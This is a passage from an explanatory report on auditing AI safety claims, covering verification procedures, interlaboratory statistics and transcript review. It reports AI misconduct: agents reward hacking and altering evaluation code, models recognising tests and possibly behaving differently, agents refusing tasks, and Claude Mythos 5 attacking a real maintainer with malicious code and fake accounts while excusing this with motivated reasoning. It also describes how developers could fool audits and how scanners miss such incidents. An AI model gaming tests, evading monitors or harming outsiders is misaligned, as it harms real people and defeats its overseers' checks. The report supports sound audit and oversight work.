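| Secure hardware | Only the developer | Output 3% slower under heavy use and 15% slower for a single request, in Cai and colleagues' test | An 8-billion-parameter model on one chip |

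Grok 4 was a leading model when Chauvin and colleagues monitored it, but the recomputation and hardware tests did not include a closed frontier model. Their costs and error rates may differ at that scale.

### A commit-and-challenge procedure

The parties can combine several of these checks so that the developer has to commit to a system before it knows the questions. For the running claim, the procedure could work like this:

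1. The developer publishes one digest of the weights and another of the settings, which include the system prompt, filters, temperature, sampling code and serving software.
2. The auditor draws 200 new requests and a seed for each, then sends them to the service.
3. The developer returns the complete outputs, including any hidden reasoning, and the auditor stores them.
4. Only then does the auditor choose at random which outputs to recompute.
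5. On a machine that both sides trust, the auditor confirms that the weights and settings match the published digests, then runs the chosen outputs through the model with their seeds.
6. The auditor compares the average gap with a threshold that the parties set beforehand from honest runs.

The order of the steps is important. If the developer saw the requests before step 1, it could train a model to refuse exactly those requests and commit to that model. If it knew in advance which outputs the auditor would recompute, it could compute those honestly and make up the rest.

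The number of outputs to recompute depends on what the auditor is looking for. If each output is about 600 tokens long, 17 outputs provide the 10,000 tokens that were enough to detect both kinds of compression in the table. Finding a few invented replies requires recomputing many more outputs. In the 200-request test, as with an exact replay, the auditor should check every output, which means recomputing only about 120,000 tokens.

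Recomputing a sample of the outputs can be enough in a larger test. In the 3,200-request test that allows 36 prohibited answers, a system with a true rate of 2% would give about 64. To pass, the developer would have to replace about 28 of them with refusals. An auditor who recomputed 320 outputs chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one replacement.

The auditor may not recognize a replacement even when it is included, because an invented refusal may be very short. In tests with the Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues used ten tokens to separate wrong-seed text from honest text and achieved a score of only 0.87. A deterministic server would help because the auditor could require an exact match.

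The developer could still cheat by using the committed model for requests with a seed and a cheaper model for all others, since few customers supply a seed and its presence may reveal the audit. The auditor should therefore send a second batch of requests without seeds through ordinary customer accounts. The trusted machine already holds the weights, so it can score these replies with *API-TAIL*'s method even though the model is closed. If the product hides the model's reasoning, the developer would have to supply that reasoning from its logs after the auditor has collected the replies.

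An account that asks for 200 sets of instructions for making dangerous chemicals will soon attract attention. The auditor should spread the requests over many accounts and mix them with ordinary questions. The contract should permit this without requiring the auditor to identify the accounts in advance.

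## Deciding whether a second result confirms the first

A developer and an auditor who test the same model will rarely get the same failure rate. Suppose the developer sends 1,000 newly drawn requests and gets 12 prohibited answers, and the auditor sends another 1,000 from the same source and gets 21, almost twice as many. Laboratories that test water, food and steel have long judged differences like this, and much of their method applies to AI audits.

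### How laboratories compare results that never match exactly

ISO 5725, an international standard in several parts, explains how to measure the precision of a test method and how to use the answer. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021), which reproduces the 2019 text of part 2, gives the basic model:

> *y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

Here *y* is one result, *m* is the average over all laboratories, *B* is the amount by which this laboratory tends to read high or low, and *e* is the random error in a single measurement. To estimate these, several laboratories each measure the same material several times. The scatter within laboratories gives the repeatability standard deviation, σᵣ. The scatter between laboratories, after allowing for that random error, gives σ_L. Together they make up the reproducibility standard deviation, σ_R:

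> σ_R² = σ_L² + σᵣ²

The current edition, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), mainly corrects typing errors and updates references.

Suppose two laboratories test the same drinking water for nitrate, which must not exceed 50 milligrams per litre. Their method has a σᵣ of 0.5 and a σ_R of 1.0. One laboratory reports 48.5 and the other 50.1. Part 6 of the standard, reprinted in Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003), sets limits on how far apart two such results should be:

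> repeatability limit *r* = 2.8σᵣ, and reproducibility limit *R* = 2.8σ_R

The difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result, and 95% of normally distributed values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Multiplying 1.96 by √2 gives 2.77, which the standard rounds up as a rule of thumb for non-statisticians. In the example, *r* is 1.4 and *R* is 2.8, so the gap of 1.6 is acceptable between two laboratories but would be suspicious if one laboratory had produced both results on the same morning.

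Extra measurements help less than one might expect. If the laboratories average *n*₁ and *n*₂ measurements, the largest acceptable gap becomes

> √(*R*² − *r*²(1 − 1/(2*n*₁) − 1/(2*n*₂)))

If each laboratory takes four measurements, the limit falls only from 2.8 to 2.5, and unlimited measurements would leave it at 2.4, because repetition does not remove a laboratory's own bias. If a gap exceeds the limit, the standard treats all the measurements as suspect, including the first laboratory's, and calls for further investigation. Auditors likewise shouldn't presume that the developer's result is right.

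Whether the water meets the legal limit is a separate question from whether the two results agree. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory that declares a pass or fail must have a decision rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty. It must agree the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one. Under a cautious rule, the water passes only if the result is below the limit by at least the expanded uncertainty, which is usually about twice the standard uncertainty. If the standard uncertainty here is about 1.0, the result must be 48 or less. Neither laboratory's result is that low, so although the two results agree, neither shows that the water is within the limit.

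Laboratories also check themselves through proficiency tests. An organizer sends portions of one material to many laboratories and gives each a score:

> *z* = (*x* − *X*)/σₚ

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the value assigned to the material and σₚ is the spread the organizer considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action, and anything in between is a warning. If the assigned value is 49.0 and σₚ is 1.0, the two laboratories score −0.5 and 1.1. A third laboratory that reported 52.4 would score 3.4 and have to find out why.

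### Applying the rules to 12 and 21 prohibited answers

ISO 5725 covers only results that are on a continuous scale and roughly normally distributed. Such a result can be calculated from a set of observations, so a rate based on 1,000 trials roughly fits, but one based on only one or two failures falls outside the standard and needs exact binomial methods.

For a failure rate *p* measured over *n* independent trials, the repeatability standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The two tests together found 33 prohibited answers in 2,000 trials, or 1.65%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points for each test. The repeatability limit is therefore about 1.1 points. The results differ by 0.9 points, which is within that limit, so one team using one method could have produced both, even before allowing for differences between the teams.

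The usual significance test leads to the same conclusion. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a *z* of about 1.6 (this is not the proficiency score). If the systems had identical failure rates, two tests would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time.

Neither result supports the claim that the rate is below 1.5%. The one-sided 95% upper bound, by the exact method described earlier, is about 1.9% for the developer and 3.0% for the auditor. With 1,000 trials, a tester can support the claim only by finding eight or fewer prohibited answers. The auditor's result does not contradict the claim, because its lower bound is about 1.4%. Pooling the two tests, which the parties should do only if they planned to, still leaves a range from about 1.2% to 2.2%.

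The correct verdict is "undecided", and the parties need more trials. If the developer's 1.2% is the true rate, a new test needs about 9,500 trials for an 80% chance of supporting the claim. If the auditor's 2.1% is the true rate, the test needs about 2,900 trials for the same chance of contradicting the claim.

### Why "no significant difference" is not confirmation

A developer could mislead readers by truthfully reporting that an independent audit found no significant difference from its own result. A significance test assumes that the two rates are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. If the test doesn't reject it, the rates may be equal, or there may be too little data to tell.

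Suppose the true rate is 1.2% in the developer's set-up and 2.4% in the auditor's, perhaps because one of them left a filter on. The significance test would miss this difference nearly half the time with 1,000 trials each, and about 85% of the time with 200 each. Under this standard, a smaller audit costs less and is more likely to be judged "consistent" even when the true rates differ.

Very large tests can show a statistically significant difference between two results that support the same conclusion. With 20,000 trials each, a difference of 0.25 percentage points can be significant even when both rates are well below the limit. Separate teams almost always differ slightly in their prompts, scoring or software, so a large enough test will detect a difference.

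An equivalence test avoids both problems by putting the burden of proof on agreement. The parties first fix a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference between the auditor's rate, *p*_A, and the developer's, *p*_D:

> (*p*_A − *p*_D) ± 1.645 × √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A + *p*_D(1 − *p*_D)/*n*_D)

The two results count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between their rates lies within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether the auditor's rate is too high, and the other whether it is too low.

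For 12 and 21 prohibited answers, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to 1.84 points. Because it extends beyond the margin of 0.5 points, the tests have not established agreement. The next table shows why an audit report should give the significance test, the equivalence test and the verdict on the claim separately.

| Developer | Auditor | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.5 points? | Claim of a rate below 1.5% |
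|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 1,000 | 21 in 1,000 | No | Not shown | Undecided in both tests |
| 160 in 20,000 | 210 in 20,000 | Yes | Yes | Supported by both |
| 100 in 20,000 | 240 in 20,000 | Yes | No | Supported by both |
| 800 in 20,000 | 820 in 20,000 | No | Yes | Contradicted by both |

In the third row, the auditor has confirmed the claim but not the developer's figure. Someone should find out why the figures differ, but a decision that depends only on the 1.5% limit need not wait for that. In the last row, the auditor has reproduced the developer's result almost exactly, but the claim is false.

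The margin within which two results count as agreeing should depend on the decision at stake. If a developer reports a rate of 0.8% against a limit of 1.5%, a margin of 0.7 points would let the auditor's rate reach the limit and still count as agreement, so the margin has to be smaller. The parties must also set it before the auditor's test, because a developer who had seen both results could propose a margin of two points and declare them equivalent.

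A narrow margin requires many trials. If both true rates are 1%, showing equivalence within 0.5 points takes about 6,800 trials from each party for an 80% chance of success. If a regulator doesn't mind the auditor's rate being lower than the developer's, the parties can test only whether it is higher by more than the margin, which takes about 4,900 trials each.

### What happened when government institutes ran the same tests

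AI testing's closest equivalent to an interlaboratory experiment is a series of joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes since renamed NAAIMES. In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They met weekly, documented their choices and used two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports two direct comparisons.

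| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, but their results still differed by more than five points. The institutes shared code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how the software extracted the answer from each reply and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. Fixing both raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points. The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. The American and Singaporean institutes had used the same eight examples, which may be why their final scores differ by only 0.2 points.

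A routine statistical check would not have found the problem. ISO 5725 uses Grubbs' test to identify an outlying laboratory, dividing the distance between its result and the average by the standard deviation of all the laboratories' results. Singapore's first score gives a value of 1.12, which is below the 5% threshold of 1.155 for three laboratories. That threshold is almost the highest value possible with three results. The institutes found the error because they could read each other's logs.

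On the reading test, which includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model invents answers, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. The British and Singaporean institutes used basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The three institutes' scores, which combine precision and recall, differed by up to 9.4 points, far more than the uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.3 points that the British and American institutes reported for their own results.

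The second exercise, conducted up to February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with less independent repetition. Singapore ran all the tests, and other institutes mainly translated requests and scored replies. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Before the main analysis, the organizers repeated the English test three times and the Japanese one twice, and judged the runs "sufficiently consistent". Readers could have checked that judgement if the organizers had fixed an equivalence margin beforehand.

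The third exercise, on AI agents, was published in January 2026. In one half, Singapore tested two unnamed models on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, running each model once per language. In the other half, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three first made sure their set-ups were consistent by running a common baseline, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They then changed one setting at a time.

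Most of the changes, including removing a tool and rewording the agent's instructions, made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature significantly reduced Model E's success rate but not Model F's. Two other sampling settings probably explain this difference. Model F's sampling was limited to the 64 most probable tokens, and to those that together made up 95% of the probability, while Model E's had no such limits. Two laboratories that both record "temperature 1.0" may therefore have tested under different conditions.

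This is useful evidence about settings but not about laboratories. The statistical model that Seah and colleagues preferred has terms for the benchmark, task, AI model, tokens, tools, instructions and temperature, but none for the institute that ran the test, so it cannot estimate σ_L, the difference between institutes that remains when everyone follows the same instructions. An auditor of the running claim has no published value for σ_L and would have to include a guess in the margin or pay for an interlaboratory experiment.

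### Tracing a real disagreement

Suppose the developer finds eight prohibited answers in 1,000 and the auditor finds 30. The *z* is now 3.6, and chance is a poor explanation. The parties should look for the cause in an order that starts with checks that need no new access to the model:

1. Re-analyse both sets of stored outputs. Each party recalculates the other's figure from the raw log, including exclusions, errors and retries. The mistake may even be in the write-up. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the third exercise, names Model F as the one that got worse at higher temperatures, while the full report names Model E.
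2. Compare the settings and requests line by line, then rerun a small batch with one difference removed at a time. The requests may differ more than either side realizes. In the second joint exercise, a translator turned a request to "forge" handwriting into one to "copy" it in Malay, which made it sound more innocent.
3. Exchange judges. Each party's judge model scores the other's stored replies, and people read the replies on which the judges disagree.
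4. Exchange harnesses. The auditor runs the developer's harness on new trials, and the developer runs the auditor's. For agents, they should also check that the tasks were possible. According to UK AISI, agents in the third exercise met faults in their virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed.
5. Check the model version, using the frozen copy and the identity tests described earlier.

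Step 2 already covers the version name and test dates. The full identity check comes last because it needs the most queries and the most cooperation from the developer. If the frozen copy is about to expire, the parties should do this check first.

Exchanging judges is especially informative because it separates the replies from the scoring. The 8 and the 30 might break down like this:

| | Scored by developer's judge | Scored by auditor's judge |
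|---|---|---|
| Developer's 1,000 replies | 8 | 24 |
| Auditor's 1,000 replies | 11 | 30 |

Changing the judge roughly triples the count, while changing the set of replies makes little difference. The two parties got similar behaviour from the model but scored it differently. If the auditor's judge flagged every reply that the developer's did, people need to read only the 35 disputed replies to see which judge follows the agreed scoring rules.

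A gap of this size between scorers is realistic. In one Japanese test in the second joint exercise, people marked 81 of one model's 400 replies as unacceptable, but the judge model marked only 41. For the other model tested, the counts were 30 and 11. The judge never rejected a reply that people had accepted, so it underestimated the failure rate both times. Across the exercise, the scorers most often disagreed about replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. Agents were even harder to score. In the third exercise, one judge model disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%.

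Human reviewers need checking too. Korean reviewers in the second exercise often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. In its introduction to a later joint evaluation with its Korean counterpart, Singapore AISI (2026) says that automated and human scores may differ because of differing opinions about a task and its context. The people who settle disputed replies should therefore not know which party produced a reply or what either judge decided. Japan's team recommended such blind scoring after the second exercise, in which annotators could see the model's identity and the automated result. Similarly, ISO 5725 suggests that if earlier results might influence an operator, the organizer can code the samples so that the operator doesn't know which ones are identical.

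Teams tend to look hardest for mistakes in the result that stands out and stop when the numbers match, which may be too soon. If Singapore's software had contained an error that happened to bring its mathematics score to 96%, nobody would have had much reason to look for it. The parties should complete the first three steps for both results, even if the first step removes the difference, and publish the original figures alongside the corrected ones. The institutes drew a similar lesson from the pilot, and discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

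### Where the laboratory comparison breaks down

A water laboratory can check whether its results are correct by testing a reference material with a certified nitrate content. It can also check whether its results agree with those of other laboratories. ISO 5725 calls the first property trueness and the second precision. No AI model comes with a certified rate of prohibited answers, so a proficiency test for AI auditors would have to use the participants' average as the assigned value. An auditor who scored replies more accurately than the others could then get a bad *z*-score.

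Part of the process can still be checked against reference answers. An organizer could send every auditor the same 1,000 stored replies, including 15 that experts had agreed were prohibited, and see how many of the 15 each auditor found. This would test the scoring but not the auditor's ability to get prohibited answers out of a model. Even the experts' labels might not apply in every country. Canada's team in the second exercise noted that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was already out of copyright in Canada, so a request meant to test for copyright violation was harmless there.

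ISO 5725 also assumes that a number of laboratories regularly use a standardized method, and estimating σ_R well requires many of them. If σ_R is twice σᵣ and each laboratory measures twice, the estimate from five laboratories could easily be wrong by 61%. That figure falls to 41% with ten laboratories, the number of members in the international network, and to 20% with forty. AI testers that share a judge model or testing platform also share its errors, so their results are not fully independent.

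An auditor needs new requests for each test because developers can train later models on requests they have seen. The new requests may be harder or easier than the old ones. The developer and the auditor can avoid a systematic difference by building one large pool of requests and dividing it at random, with the auditor's share kept secret. Any difference in difficulty between the shares is then due to chance, and the standard error already accounts for it if the requests are independent. Each audit uses up part of the pool, so someone has to keep paying for new requests.

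## Finding errors that repetition does not reveal

Two test results can agree closely because both contain the same mistake. Running more trials reduces random error, which comes from chance, such as which replies the model happens to give. It does not reduce systematic error, which pushes every result in the same direction.

Suppose a model gives prohibited answers to 2% of requests, but the judge model misses half of those answers. The measured rate will centre on 1%. Random error has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points with 200 trials and 0.07 points with 20,000, but the judge's error lowers the measured rate by one point in both cases. In the 3,200-trial test described earlier, this system would pass the 1.5% limit about 80% of the time, although its true rate is above the limit. In a test of 20,000 trials it would pass practically every time, so a bigger test with the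 same judge makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Auditors can find many such errors by reading what happened in the trials instead of counting the outcomes.

| Error | Usual effect | Signs in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Model looks more capable | A success in very few steps; the agent opened the scoring code or a hidden answer |
| Answers seen in training | Model looks more capable, or safer | Details that were not in the prompt; worse results on new items |
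| Broken task | Model looks less capable | Almost every model fails, including the best ones; the same tool error recurs |
| Refusal counted as inability | Model looks less capable | The agent declines, or drifts into side activities |
| Biased judge model | Either | Human reviewers disagree with the judge mostly in one direction |
| Evaluation awareness | Usually, model looks safer | Reasoning that mentions a test, or what a score might lead to |

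### Scores that are too high

A model is reward hacking when it exploits a flaw in a test to get credit for work it has not done. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers then found that some of them came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Rerunning the tasks would probably have produced more reward hacking and another estimate near 13 hours.

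Cheating by AI agents is widespread. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several testing organizations. Some agents found the answers to hacking challenges in blog posts, some looked up a bug's fix in the later history of the code they were supposed to repair, and others altered the evaluation code to report success.

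The corrected figure may also be wrong. An agent that took a shortcut might have completed the task without it, so counting the run as a failure could understate what the model can do. That error would help a developer who claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The auditor should close the shortcut, rerun the affected tasks and publish both estimates, along with the reason for disqualifying each success.

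Training can also inflate a score if the training data included the test items or close variants, because the model may have memorized the answers. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. In the running example, a developer might have trained the model to refuse a published list of harmful requests. The model could then answer 0.2% of the published requests and 2.5% of new ones, and repeating the test on the published list would never reveal the second figure.

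### Scores that are too low

A test can also make a model look less capable than it is, which matters most when the developer claims that the model cannot do something dangerous. Kirgis and colleagues examined the results of 13 agents on a test in which agents act as airline customer-service staff. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They then gave judge models the full transcript and the official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the agent deserved to pass. Finally, they checked each task by hand.

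Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers removed all 25, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. But their search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. An auditor should check the tasks that every agent passes just as carefully.

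A refusal can also be mistaken for inability. Researchers at UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and other organizations give an example from a set of hacking challenges (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*). Scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the worst transcripts. In several, the agent had called a step "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

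A judge model replaced the word search and sorted transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance of the task without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal. Counting refusals separately can change the score considerably. If an agent succeeds in 40 of 400 attempts and refuses 120, its success rate is 10% across all attempts but 14% across those it did not refuse. Even 14% may underestimate the agent's ability, because agents may refuse the tasks they would do best. A version of the model trained not to refuse would give a better estimate, if the developer will provide one.

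### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge model can miss prohibited replies and can also flag acceptable ones. If *p* is the true rate of prohibited replies, *s* is the share of them that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags in total is

> *a* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge flags 1.2% of replies. If it catches 80% of prohibited replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable ones, the true rate is about 0.9%, which is below the limit of 1.5%. If it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%, the true rate is about 1.8%, which is above it. Readers given only the 1.2% can't tell whether the claim is true.

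A judge model's error rates may also differ between the models it scores. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges can prefer longer replies and favour their own output or that of similar models. A developer that uses a judge from the same family as its model should therefore measure the judge's errors on that model's replies rather than borrow figures from an earlier study.

### When the model recognizes the test

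Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if given a reason to. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But in 52% of these samples, the reasoning traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The warning probably revealed that the model was being tested. The scores are still somewhat reassuring, but they show less about what GPT-5.5 would do if it believed the warning.

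Models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for how often its models' internal activity showed them treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. These figures cannot be compared with Apollo's 52%, which came from written reasoning in a different test. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, both of which a reader needs to adjust a safety result.

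An auditor with access to reasoning traces can roughly check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose the 3,200-trial test finds 24 prohibited answers, or 0.75%, which supports the claim in the running example. The traces show that the model suspected a test in half of the trials, and only two of the 24 answers came from that half. In the other 1,600 trials, the rate is 1.4%, with an upper 95% bound of about 2.0%. If real requests rarely look like tests, 1.4% is the better estimate of the rate in actual use, and the claim is undecided.

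This comparison has two weaknesses. The requests that look like tests may also be the ones the model would refuse anyway, which auditors can address by writing two versions of each request, one with the obvious signs of a test removed. A model can also recognize a test without writing that it has, and detecting this requires access to the model's internal activity.

### How to review the transcripts

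An auditor needs a complete set of transcripts before reading any of them. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had reached the real internet during hacking tests, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a whole set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company came across the set in August while preparing files for METR.

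Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is useful but limited evidence that the search misses few serious incidents, because a search with only a 50% chance of catching each one would still find all four about 6% of the time.

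Reviewers should read some transcripts chosen at random and others chosen because they look suspicious. Only the random ones can be used to estimate how common a problem is. If reviewers read 60 random transcripts and find no shortcuts, up to about 5% of all the transcripts could still contain one. For the suspicious group, Dubois and colleagues suggest successes that took surprisingly few steps, runs that nearly reached a token limit, scores close to the pass mark, tasks with very different results across attempts, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reading a few turns before and after a suspicious moment may be more useful than reading a whole transcript.

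A scanner is any automatic method of finding a pattern in transcripts, from a word search to a judge model. Dubois and colleagues advise defining the pattern in detail, with examples of what does and doesn't count. They also advise making the scanner cite the lines it relies on, because scanners sometimes report things that are not there. Scanners also sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it. A new judge model needs a new check, even if the instructions stay the same.

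**Human labels.** The transcripts that people label, again without seeing the automatic verdicts, must include some that the scanner did not flag. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using transcripts that were not used to write the scanner's instructions. For rare and serious events, they would accept more false alarms to reduce misses, since people can easily read the few transcripts that the scanner flags.

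Misses are much harder to rule out by reading a random sample. Suppose a scanner flags 24 of 3,200 replies, and reviewers read 200 of the rest without finding a prohibited one. At the upper 95% confidence bound, the scanner could still have missed about 47 prohibited replies, which would raise the rate of prohibited replies to 2.2%. Running the scanner on 100 replies that people have already judged prohibited is more efficient. If it flags all 100, it probably catches at least 97% of such replies, so it missed at most about one among the 3,200. This works only if the 100 resemble the prohibited replies that the tested system produces. Blunt answers from a version trained not to refuse would be too easy to detect, because scorers have the most trouble with prohibited replies that open with a warning.

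**Agreement between reviewers.** When the labels involve judgement, at least two people should label the same transcripts. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 15 of 1,000 replies but agree on only five of them. They gave the same label to 980 replies, or 98%, although they disagreed about most of the replies that either of them flagged. Fleiss' kappa, one of the measures that Dubois and colleagues list, corrects for chance:

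> *κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two people each flag 1.5% of replies and agree on about 98% of all replies, *κ* is only about 0.32, because they would agree on 97.0% by flagging at random. A low *κ* usually means that the definition needs work, and the auditor should rewrite it and relabel the replies before using the labels to check a judge model.

**Excluding runs.** Dubois and colleagues dropped empty and incomplete runs from their example. In a safety audit, that rule could remove the evidence that matters, since an agent may run out of tokens while doing harm. The parties should set the exclusion rules in advance, and the rules must apply to successes and failures alike. Whoever decides whether a task is broken should not know which models passed it.

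### One incident, two investigations

In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people during UK AISI's hacking tests. The institute and Anthropic both examined the transcripts and published their assessments on 23 October. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

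Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that UK AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The two rates, 8% and 21%, have different denominators because Anthropic counted only its own model's runs.

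Cyber Daily reports that UK AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and said this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The institute had also switched on internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. A broken task can therefore lower a capability score and provoke conduct that a working task might not.

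#### How the institute reconstructed the event

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments. When an agent's transcript becomes too long, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.

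The model continued from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection generated the responses to the model's actions. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model. They also asked the models directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

These new trials could show whether added information changed behaviour, but because they began from a reconstructed starting point, they could not establish what the original run would have done with different information. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said in more than half of the samples that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

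The 100% rate doesn't conflict with the nine of 43 in the original test, because every continuation began after the model had prepared an attack, whereas the original runs began at the start of the task. The continuations help show whether the model would stop at that point, and the original runs help show how often it would reach it.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed clear evidence of a gap between their answers and their behaviour.

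Mythos 5 often justified its answers badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should point in both directions, so this pattern suggests a systematic error in the model's reasoning. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks encouraged it, but acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

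A scanner may miss a problem in a transcript if the model's reasoning excuses it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. An auditor could run one scanner on the full transcript and another on only the model's actions and the task's rules, then have people examine the cases where the two disagree.

#### A broader test and the remaining disagreement

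The institute also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, with two to five runs of each for the main results. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and additional information from the transcripts.

| Model | Rate | What the transcripts add |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Considered that this might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
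| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Reached its length limit in 153 of 200 runs, so the rate may be too low |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that its tool results were fabricated |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Also ran the simulations and labelled the results |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
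| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Usually gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more than it would in reality, and one that suspects an alignment test may attack less. Using Opus 5 as the judge may also bias the results, since four of the other seven models came from Anthropic too. Having people or another company's model relabel a sample would show whether this matters.

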